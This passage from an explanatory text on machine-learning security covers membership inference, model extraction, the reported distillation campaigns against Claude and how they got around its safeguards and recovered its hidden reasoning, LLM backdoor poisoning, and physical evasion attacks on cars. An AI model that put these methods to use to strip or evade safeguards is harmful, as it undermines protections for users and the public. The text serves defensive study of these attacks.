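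### Membership inference and data extraction

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a model usually fits them better than similar examples it hasn't seen. Membership inference exploits this difference. The attacker computes the loss, *L(w, x, y)*, for one person's record and guesses that the record was in the training set if the loss is below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train surrogate models with and without similar records and compare the losses.

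A positive result from a test of whether someone was in a training set may be weak evidence. Suppose the test flags 10% of the people in a clinic's training set and 1% of everyone else. If an attacker tries it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the set, it flags 10 of those 100 and 99 of the others. The attack can still do harm, because an employer who acted on the list would treat people unfairly, most of whom had never been to the clinic.

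To extract data from a language model, an attacker might enter the beginning of a document and check whether the model reproduces the rest word for word, including details such as a phone number or a diagnosis. This works best on text that appeared many times in the training data. The harm is usually to someone's privacy, reputation or finances, but it could be physical if a violent former partner obtained the victim's address.

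Copying a model first can reduce the number of queries a privacy attack needs. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. An earlier method reconstructed recognisable faces from the model's answers, but would have needed about 800,000 queries for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to extract an approximate copy, then reconstructed the faces from that. The results looked the same as those from the original model.

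### The distillation campaigns against Claude

The most extensive extraction reported so far relies on distillation and makes no attempt to recover weights:

*minimise over v the total of L(v, x, f(x))*

Here *v* stands for the new model's weights, and the stronger model's answer, *f(x)*, replaces the correct label. The method needs no confidence values.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Some requests asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer. Others had it grade answers so the scores could guide another model's training.

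Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven companies and gave much larger numbers:

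| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
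| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The counts also don't measure how much any model improved. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely.

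The September report also describes harm to people who had no part in the copying. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model, and kept some of the exchanges for training. One engineer's requests included working passwords for several large Chinese companies. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' conversations through Claude, along with names and contact details. These people lost their privacy because of how the companies gathered training data, without anyone extracting their information from a model.

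### Whether safeguards survive copying

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and often run filters over what users send and what the model writes. A company that trains its own model on such a model's answers to programming questions makes it better at programming, but those answers contain few refusals to learn from. The filters are separate programs, so the company's model doesn't acquire them.

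In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were unlikely to keep its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". Both are the company's own assessments, and it has a commercial interest in them. A distiller could add its own safeguards, or copy Claude's refusals by sending it dangerous requests, so the safety of a copy depends mostly on what its developer does. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has alleged that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

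Distilling a model may transfer dangerous skills even if the distiller never asks about them. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distilling a leading model could help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning carrying over from one subject to another.

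Safeguards on the original model can still limit what a distiller gets. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to a rival American company's best model and an earlier Claude model, which it thought were less well protected. Zhipu then released GLM-5.3, which a US testing centre judged the most capable open-weights model for cyberattacks to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anyone can download an open-weights model and retrain it to remove refusals. Extraction could therefore plausibly lead to serious harm, although nobody has published an estimate of how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from distillation.

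### Is distillation theft?

US officials have called distillation theft. In July 2026, Kratsios accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology" to make its Kimi K3 model, and a State Department official called it a "heist". AI experts countered that a model's outputs are not copyrighted and that distillation isn't theft of intellectual property, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

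A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked the charge by pointing out that Anthropic's Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 followed on 15 July. Two weeks is too short to train a leading model from scratch, but it might be enough to collect answers for a last round of fine-tuning, and earlier Claude models had been available for much longer. Anthropic's September report says that most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, a different Claude model. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's.

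Two days of official statements in September did little to settle the matter. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six companies of making distillation the core of their development, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It says Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. But its details are not always consistent. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, though Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

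China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless" and a pretext for an industrial monopoly, according to *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* in The Straits Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run *Global Times*.

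The charge of double standards has some support outside China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse the same American developers of training on others' work without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its models.

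Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and objects to the secrecy, the lack of permission and the fraud. These objections are easier to judge separately than together as "theft". Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is a crime almost anywhere, whatever the answers are used for, but training on answers from a legitimately paid-for account may break only the terms of service. In either case, a model without safeguards is equally dangerous however its developer got the training data.

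The US government had so far responded cautiously. In a memo of 23 April, the White House told federal departments to share intelligence with AI developers and help them strengthen their defences, but The Next Web noted that the memo was not binding and announced no sanctions. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

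### Defences and what they protect

Query limits protect models that take many queries to copy, but they would not have stopped an attack that needed only 41. Against distillation, they fail if the attacker can keep opening accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is fewer than 860 per account on average, which a busy customer's software could easily send. Anthropic therefore tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation, and can demand proof of identity. Neither measure stops a company from buying logs of other people's conversations with Claude, as SenseTime allegedly did.

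A less detailed answer is less useful to the attacker. When Tramèr and colleagues assumed that a service returned only labels, they needed up to 100 times as many queries, but could still make copies that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs. Rounding protects the fraud detector even less. If it rounded its outputs to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the attacker would calculate weights of 1.79 and −0.81 and an offset of 0.41. The weights are wrong, but they point in nearly the right direction. Using them, the attacker would move from (1, 0) to about (−0.02, 0.46), where the real score is 0.004, and a slightly longer step would get the payment through.

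The most valuable detail to extract from Claude is the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic returned only a coded reference to this text, but Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved the references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Anthropic has since restricted how reasoning can move between accounts and added a classifier to catch extraction attempts. In October, it announced that distillers were getting 10 to 100 times less reasoning text than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

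That figure comes from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new methods, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The defences can also block requests from legitimate customers. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, but that could still mean up to 1,000 in every million requests. Since 24 September it has also charged for some blocked requests.

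The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that those answers are less useful for training. This is riskier than blocking, because a wrongly suspected customer may unknowingly rely on a worse answer. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic at first hid the anti-distillation measures in Fable 5, then made them visible after developers protested.

Watermarking can help an owner prove copying, though it doesn't prevent it. In one method, the owner secretly marks half of the vocabulary and makes the model slightly favour those words whenever several would do. Ordinary text with 1,000 such choices should contain about 500 marked words, give or take 16, so 600 would be very strong evidence of a watermark. A model trained on the marked text may pick up a weaker version of the same preference. If it chose marked words 52% of the time, the owner would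 need around 10,000 choices to be reasonably sure. The distiller can weaken the evidence further by rewriting the answers before training on them.

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data but does nothing to keep the model itself secret. The developer limits how much any one record can change the weights during training, then adds random noise. For any two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record, and any set of possible models, *S*, the guarantee in its simplest form is

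*P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ eᵋ · P(training on D′ gives a model in S)*

Here *ε* measures privacy loss, so a smaller *ε* means stronger protection. With *ε* = 1, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of the people in the data, compared with 10% in the clinic example. The noise makes the model less accurate, often most of all on rare cases. The guarantee is weaker for anyone whose details appear in many records.

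### Is it easier to build a model than to copy one?

Someone who wants a language model without safeguards can download one with open weights and retrain it, which takes far less effort than sending millions of queries to Claude through fake accounts. Distillation also still requires engineers and computers, and Anthropic itself says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The companies it accuses could all build capable models anyway, so distillation would mainly save them time and money.

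This objection is convincing when an individual extracts the model, but less so when a company does it and publishes the weights of its own model. If distillation makes an open model better at cyberattacks, everyone who downloads it gets that improvement, including people who could never have run the distillation campaign.

Smaller models can also be very cheap to copy. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes imitating commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The paper puts the cost at under $300, including about $88 for OpenAI's outputs and $68 for Cohere's. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because the researchers could guess which public model it was based on and start from the same one.

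To get past a particular fraud detector, an evasion attacker needs to know what that detector gets wrong, and a home-made detector may make different mistakes, however good it is. A copy of the real detector doesn't have to be perfect. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) advises against aiming for 100% accuracy, partly because companies may retune their models daily and a perfect copy would soon be out of date. A model inside a car may go much longer without an update, which would give an attacker more time to use the copy.

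## Why some researchers would secure the system instead of the model

Some security researchers think it is a mistake to rank evasion, poisoning and extraction at all. A model is only one part of a product, and attackers will take the easiest way to get what they want, which may not involve the model. For example, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that someone who wanted to change a patient's diagnosis could edit the patient's medical record with much less effort than it would take to alter a scan so that a diagnostic model misread it.

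On this view, developers should start from what an attacker could gain and then close the easiest routes to it. The best defence may be a stricter login, a limit on queries or a second check by a person, even if the model stays just as easy to fool. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) made part of this argument early on. It questioned how the standard test of robustness applies to deployed models, and found that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

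### What attackers have done

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no attacks that used gradients. They then examined phishing pages that a security company's detector had difficulty classifying. Vassilev and colleagues describe this second study.

Accounts of this study give different sample sizes. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022, while Vassilev and colleagues write of 4,600 samples. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) mentions over 9,000 "evasions" in a month, though a detector can be uncertain about a page without missing it. The evidence on tactics comes from only 100 pages, which Apruzzese and colleagues have published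 as screenshots.

Most of the 9,000 pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In the smaller set, attackers had changed the style of the company's name (25 cases), blurred the logo (23), cropped it (20) or left out the name (16). The counts for all 11 tactics total 147, so some pages evidently combined tactics. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reproduces these counts from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The pages got past the model that compares images, but other parts of the detection system still identified them as phishing.

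If a phishing page gets through every automatic check, the last defence is the person looking at it. Draganovic and colleagues showed such pages to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as phishing. The researchers suggest that companies first fix the detection errors on pages that would also fool a person.

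Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block attacks that rely on many requests, so an attacker who needs hundreds of them may never reach the deep learning in the last layer. The detector's response is also delayed and depends on several layers, so attackers have trouble learning from it.

If four layers each stopped 80% of attacks independently, about one attack in 600 (0.2⁴) would get through. But real layers don't always fail independently. A trick that gets past one may also get past the next, and then far more attacks succeed.

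Attacks on face recognition have been just as simple. In a fraud that began in 2018, two people animated photographs of strangers with a deepfake app and used a modified phone to feed the video into a Chinese government face check, bypassing the camera. The fraud brought in $77 million through fake tax invoices. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) count this as real evasion, but by brute force. Neither this attack nor the masks and deepfakes in the 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me required gradients. Raff and colleagues suggest that the tax office should have registered people in person and given them a cryptographic key.

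Researchers have used more sophisticated methods against commercial products. Some were able to copy Proofpoint's email filter because the company wrote its model's scores into the headers of the emails it scanned. Eykholt and colleagues treat the scores as a data leak, which the company could have closed without changing the model. Raff and colleagues rate the risk as low because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of Proofpoint's system.

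The antivirus company Cylance had a problem that was harder to fix outside the model. To prevent false alarms, its product contained a list of features that marked a program as harmless. Outsiders recovered the list from the software, added those features to malicious files, and got them past the detector. Raff and colleagues concede that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies, because anyone can buy antivirus software and take it apart. Carmakers have a similar problem, since their customers own the computer that runs the model.

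### What academic attacks assume

According to Eykholt and colleagues, researchers assume attackers have too much access and expect too much of defences. Their main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital model for detecting staff who open patient records without good reason. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, makes extra requests to hide the improper one. Even in the weaker version, the attacker knows the model's weights and 30% of the week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of only 140. Anyone who could get the rest of those requests, and the model too, could probably bypass the detector altogether.

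Reviewers often expect a defence to withstand an attacker who knows exactly how it works and can query it without limit. Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023. They worry that researchers will give up on defences that only slow attackers down. But reviewers have reason to be strict, because more than thirty published defences later failed.

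The gap between papers and practice may be widest in network intrusion detection. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both argue that the attacks in papers are impractical there. Attackers normally can't see the weights of a company's detector or query it. They also can't change each feature independently, since sending more packets, for instance, also changes the total amount of data. The 2026 paper considers simple changes to the traffic more practical, because they require neither knowledge of the model nor queries. So the criticism applies more to gradient attacks than to evasion in general.

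Researchers may also measure the cost of attacks badly. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only three of the 88 conference papers they counted from 2019 to 2021 gave a cost in money, and none accounted for people's work. A criminal who pays for labour may prefer an attack that takes twice as many queries but half as many days.

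### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* gives the best available estimate of how often an attacker would have the access that researchers assume. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what people outside the company could see or change. About a third (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but gave them no access to the weights or training data. Another quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access.

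The conditions for white-box evasion existed in only 4.1% of cases. If the attacker didn't need the weights, the figure rose to 34.6%. Outsiders could in principle copy 35.3% of the models by querying them. Only 6.6% of practitioners said their training data was open to outsiders.

This last figure probably understates the risk of poisoning. Among practitioners who kept their training data closed, about 17% took more than half of it from public sources, where an outsider might alter it before collection. Nearly half of all practitioners fine-tuned models from third parties, which could already contain backdoors. Most poisoning papers in an earlier review assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, which was rarely possible in practice. But as few as 250 documents may be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model.

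Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that companies allowed with the number that published attacks needed:

| Number of queries | Practitioners who allowed this many | Black-box evasion papers that needed this many | Model-stealing papers that needed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
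| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining practitioners didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on query budgets that companies rarely set. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or there is no limit, and those cases make up about 24% of the sample. So the mismatch is smaller than it looks from the middle rows of the table.

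The survey covers only access that practitioners knew about and were willing to report, so it leaves out leaks like Proofpoint's. It also counts every project equally, whether the model sorts invoices or steers a car, and only 9.2% of the practitioners worked in or for the car industry.

### Watching for repeated queries

Many black-box attacks send nearly the same input repeatedly. Eykholt and colleagues tested whether a defender could notice this, using ResNet-18, a common image classifier. They trained one version normally and another with adversarial training, then attacked each with projected gradient descent and with Square, a black-box method that alters random square patches of an image. Without monitoring, each attack succeeded in all 100 trials.

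The researchers then added one of three detectors, each of which compared a new query with the previous 50. The distance detector raised an alarm if two images differed by no more than 8/255 at every point. The other two computed a short code for each image, designed so that similar images would get matching codes. An attacker now had to fool the model before setting off an alarm. The table gives the number of attacks caught in each set of 100:

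| Detector | Gradient attack, normal model | Gradient attack, adversarially trained model | Square, normal model | Square, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 65 | 94 | 66 | 76 |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | 51 | 87 | 83 | 92 |
| Blacklight | 59 | 93 | 76 | 87 |

Every detector caught more attacks on the adversarially trained model. Fooling that model took more steps, so the attacker sent more similar queries and was more likely to set off an alarm. Securing the model and securing the system therefore worked better together than either did alone. Attackers who hid their probes among harmless queries succeeded more often, but had to send many more queries.

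False alarms could make such monitoring unusable, since different customers may send similar inputs. When Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 10,000 small photographs, 117,577 pictures of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, it raised no false alarms. But those photographs and voice commands were recorded separately, while a car's camera takes many nearly identical pictures every second, so a detector that looks for similar images would raise alarms constantly during normal driving.

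Monitoring also can't catch an attack that someone prepares elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could send ordinary queries, train a surrogate model on the answers, and develop the attack against it offline.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

A more robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Raff and colleagues analyze this tradeoff with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the accuracy of the normal model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones.

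If every error costs the same, the normal model's cost per input is

*(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + pA*

The first term covers ordinary mistakes and the second covers attacks. The robust model's cost is its error rate, *1 − A + z*. The two are equal when

*z = pA*

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.01 × 95 = 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

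Few robust image models come close to this. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the monitoring experiment was 82.6% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 93.07% for the normal version. By the formula, the adversarially trained version would be worth using only if more than 11% of inputs were attacks. But it classified only about 52% of images correctly under the gradient attack, and using that figure raises the threshold to about 17%.

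Robust training also costs money. If the extra training cost comes to *D* per prediction, a robust model pays for itself only if each error costs at least

*c = D / (pA − z)*

Suppose that robust training costs an extra $1 million and the model will make 100 million predictions, so *D* is one cent. If the model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, an error has to cost at least $2.22 for robust training to pay off. With only a million predictions, an error has to cost at least $222. If *z* is larger than *pA*, robust training doesn't pay off however much an error costs. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

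But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. They acknowledge that a successful attack may cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary mistake. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. They don't solve their equation for this case, but it is easy to do. If an attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the two models cost the same when

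*(1 − p)(1 − A) + kp = (1 − A + z)(1 − p + kp)*

which gives

*z = kpA / (1 + (k − 1)p)*

With *A* = 0.95, *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, the developer can accept a loss of about 48 percentage points instead of 0.95 points. An otherwise poor model would be preferable if it stopped the attacks. For the ResNet-18, the robust version would be justified if attacks made up about 0.2% of inputs, instead of 17%.

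Severe harm can therefore reverse the advice, but only if an attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. A car that misses a stop sign may hit someone just as hard whether the cause was snow or a sticker. In that case *k* is close to 1, and the original advice still holds. *k* is larger if attackers can choose the busiest junction or cause the same error in many cars at once.

The answer also depends on how common attacks are. If only one input in 100,000 is an attack, even with *k* = 100, a defense is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Raff and colleagues suggest estimating *p* by carefully checking a random sample of predictions. If checking 3,000 predictions turns up no attacks, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks, so this method works better for spam than for rare attacks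 on cars.

### A ranking after all

Raff and colleagues also use their cost model to judge which attacks an average company should worry about. "Realistic" attacks could plausibly succeed, and robust models would be an important defence against them. "Solvable" attacks could happen, but other tools handle them well. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company is negligent, and "impractical" ones need more information than they are worth to the attacker.

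| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Extraction | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

Even researchers who want to look beyond the model put evasion first, because an evasion attacker needs only the access that ordinary customers have. But they based their ratings on their own judgement of each attack's likelihood and cost, and other evidence contradicts several of the ratings.

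For poisoning, they recommend cryptographically signing each training example and its label, so that any later change is obvious and the company can go back to an earlier, clean version of the data. This works if someone alters the data after the company has collected it. It does much less against false text on a public website, because the text would already be poisoned when the company signed it.

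These researchers call extraction solvable because differential privacy can protect training data and because they think building a model is usually easier than stealing one. For example, a thief who copied one language pair from a translation service with more than 100 languages would still have roughly 5,000 pairs left to copy. However, the reported distillation campaigns against Claude suggest that some companies find copying worthwhile.

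White-box attacks are also practical when the weights are public or the model runs on a customer's device, as in the Cylance case. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for such products. They also tell governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to take the risk seriously. These recommendations depend on who might attack and what they could gain, so they might not cover a product that could injure people but offers attackers little profit.

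### Attacks that nobody notices

Gradient attacks may go unrecorded partly because companies don't detect them. A successful evasion attack looks like an ordinary model error, and a company that doesn't notice the attack can't report it to an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". They call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples after the fact.

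Their phishing sample has the same weakness, because it consisted of pages the detector was uncertain about. A skilled attacker would try to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and a page that succeeded would never have reached the analysts. So the sample is good evidence that simple tactics are common, but weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

Practitioners can't fill this gap either. Grosse and colleagues asked them to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested people were guessing, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

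An experiment on Gmail shows that a gradient attack can work against a real product with several layers of security. Gmail first scans attachments for known malware. A model called Magika then helps identify the file's type, so that Gmail can send a PDF, for instance, to a scanner that specialises in PDFs. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked Magika instead of the scanners in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). If they could get Magika to misidentify a malicious PDF, Gmail would send it to a scanner that wasn't designed for PDFs.

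Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. The researchers looked for bytes they could alter without breaking the file, such as those in comments, and used gradients to choose the changes. Altering 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. Google had published the model, and Gmail was using the same weights, so this was a white-box attack on a system in daily use.

For the full attack on Gmail to work, the researchers had to remove the file extension, because Gmail sent any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. They also chose malware that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise. Gmail then delivered the malicious PDF to a second account they controlled. The recipient's computer might fail to open a file without an extension, although this one opened correctly on one version of Linux.

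Both sides can cite this result. A simple rule about file extensions blocked the easiest form of the attack, as those who favour securing the system would expect. But a flaw in one model also kept the file from reaching the specialised scanner. Judging the system by its number of layers would therefore have made Google overconfident in it.

The repair involved both the model and the system around it. Keeping a retrained version of Magika secret reduced attackers' success rate to 35% when they altered ten bytes, but they could regain much of their success by training several surrogate models. Nasr and colleagues then developed a stronger defence, which Gmail now uses. Even with ample resources and 50 altered bytes, an attacker succeeded against it only 20% of the time. The researchers wanted to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's security.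 They consider this a more realistic goal for a deployed product than a perfectly robust model, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of adversarial examples.

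## Whether fooling a model leads to physical harm

In a car, as in Gmail, the software around the models can stop an attack after a model has given the wrong answer. Stickers on a stop sign can lead to injury only if the sign-reading model misreads the sign, the planning software carries on as if there were no sign, the car enters the junction without braking, and another road user is in its path. An attentive driver can still prevent the crash.

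Researchers have often shown that the first step works, and occasionally that the next two do. Simulated cars have run stop signs and hit pedestrians, and a real Tesla has steered into the oncoming lane. But most of the published sign-hiding attacks that researchers tried on commercial cars failed, and none of the studies described here reports an injury. An attack that causes a system-level failure may still harm nobody. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define one as any departure from the vehicle's functional or safety requirements, which would include rolling over the stop line at an empty junction.

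### The early demonstrations

Eykholt and colleagues tested their stop-sign stickers on the road in 2017, but no car acted on the result. They fixed a smartphone to a car, began recording about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 mph, and kept every tenth frame. They cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before passing it to the classifier, whereas a self-driving car has to find the sign on its own. With a less precise, partly random crop, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer for 70% of images on average, and some wrong answer for 90%.

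The researchers expected a car to classify several frames and use the majority result, but this would not have helped much against their stickers. If the classifier misread each frame with an independent probability of 84.8%, a majority vote over five frames would be wrong about 97% of the time. Voting protects the car only if the attack works on fewer than half of the frames.

Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, describe an early dispute over object detectors, which find the sign in the scene themselves. Lu and colleagues showed that two standard detectors withstood the attacks on stop signs proposed up to then. Lu's group later fooled a detector, but only with large, visible changes to the sign.

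In 2019, a security team at the Chinese company Tencent pasted a few small stickers on the road at an intersection and drove a Tesla towards them in Autosteer, the mode that keeps the car in its lane. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* reports that the software treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right. Halfway across the intersection, it mistook the line on the left of the correct lane for the one on the right, and the car entered the oncoming lane.

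The team concluded that the car steered by what its cameras identified as lanes, without checking whether a lane led into oncoming traffic. Hiding a real lane line had been much harder than adding a false one. The team expected a driver to notice even the smallest patches that worked. They suspected Tesla had trained the model on many broken and partly covered lines, which would help it find worn markings. They then tried false lines because the model was so good at finding real ones.

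Tesla replied that the problem was not "realistic" and that it expected the driver to take over if the car failed to recognise lanes, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. But in this test the car confidently detected a lane that did not exist, so it might not have given the driver any warning. The team used software from 2018, so their result is weak evidence about Teslas on sale now.

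### Tracking and braking distance

A driving system usually uses more than one frame to decide how to act. A program called a tracker follows each object from frame to frame. It starts a track after several detections in a row and deletes it after several misses in a row. Baidu's driving system, Apollo, starts a track after four detections and deletes it after six misses. To make a car run a stop sign, an attacker has to keep the tracker from starting a track for the sign, or get the track deleted, before the car needs to brake.

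The distance a car needs to stop is

*v² / 2a*

where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, a car needs about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 at 30 mph and 20 at 35 mph. An attack that hides the sign only at closer range comes too late, because the car is already braking.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size stop signs with three of the attacks on them and filmed the signs from a realistic position at the roadside, from 45 metres away down to 4. They measured how often four detectors found the sign in each distance range, then fed these rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and brakes. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the five pairings of attack and detector made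 the car cross the stop line.

In the most successful pairing, the detector missed the altered sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over nine distance ranges. But in the five ranges beyond 20 metres, it also missed the unaltered sign. Much of the attack's apparent success therefore came from the detector's short range.

The detection rate at close range also shows why the tracker did not lose the sign. At 30 mph, the car had to react before it was 15 metres from the sign. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. If misses were independent, the chance of missing six frames in a row would be less than one in a million.

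The researchers then redesigned the attacks. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears in the image with a width of

*s = fL / D*

where *f* is the focal length of the camera. A car at constant speed spends the same time on every metre of road, so the share of frames in which the sign has width *s* is proportional to *1/s²*. The sign is therefore small in most frames, but earlier attackers had prepared their patterns for all sizes equally. The new patterns followed the real distribution and were optimised only for distances at which hiding the sign could affect braking. With both changes, the simulated car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs. Either change alone achieved less than 30%.

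Faster cars were easier to attack because they have to start braking further from the sign, where it looks smaller. Against the newest detector, the redesigned attack succeeded in 10% of runs at 25 mph and 100% at 35 mph. Cars that brake gently also have to start further away. At 35 mph, a car braking at 3.4 metres per second squared needs 36 metres to stop, compared with 20 metres under harder braking. In a separate comparison at that speed, the original attack sometimes worked on a car that braked gently but never on one that braked hard.

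The earlier attacks sometimes caused collisions in simulation. When the pedestrian wore a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector, the simulated car hit them in 47% of runs. The redesigned pattern raised that to 82%.

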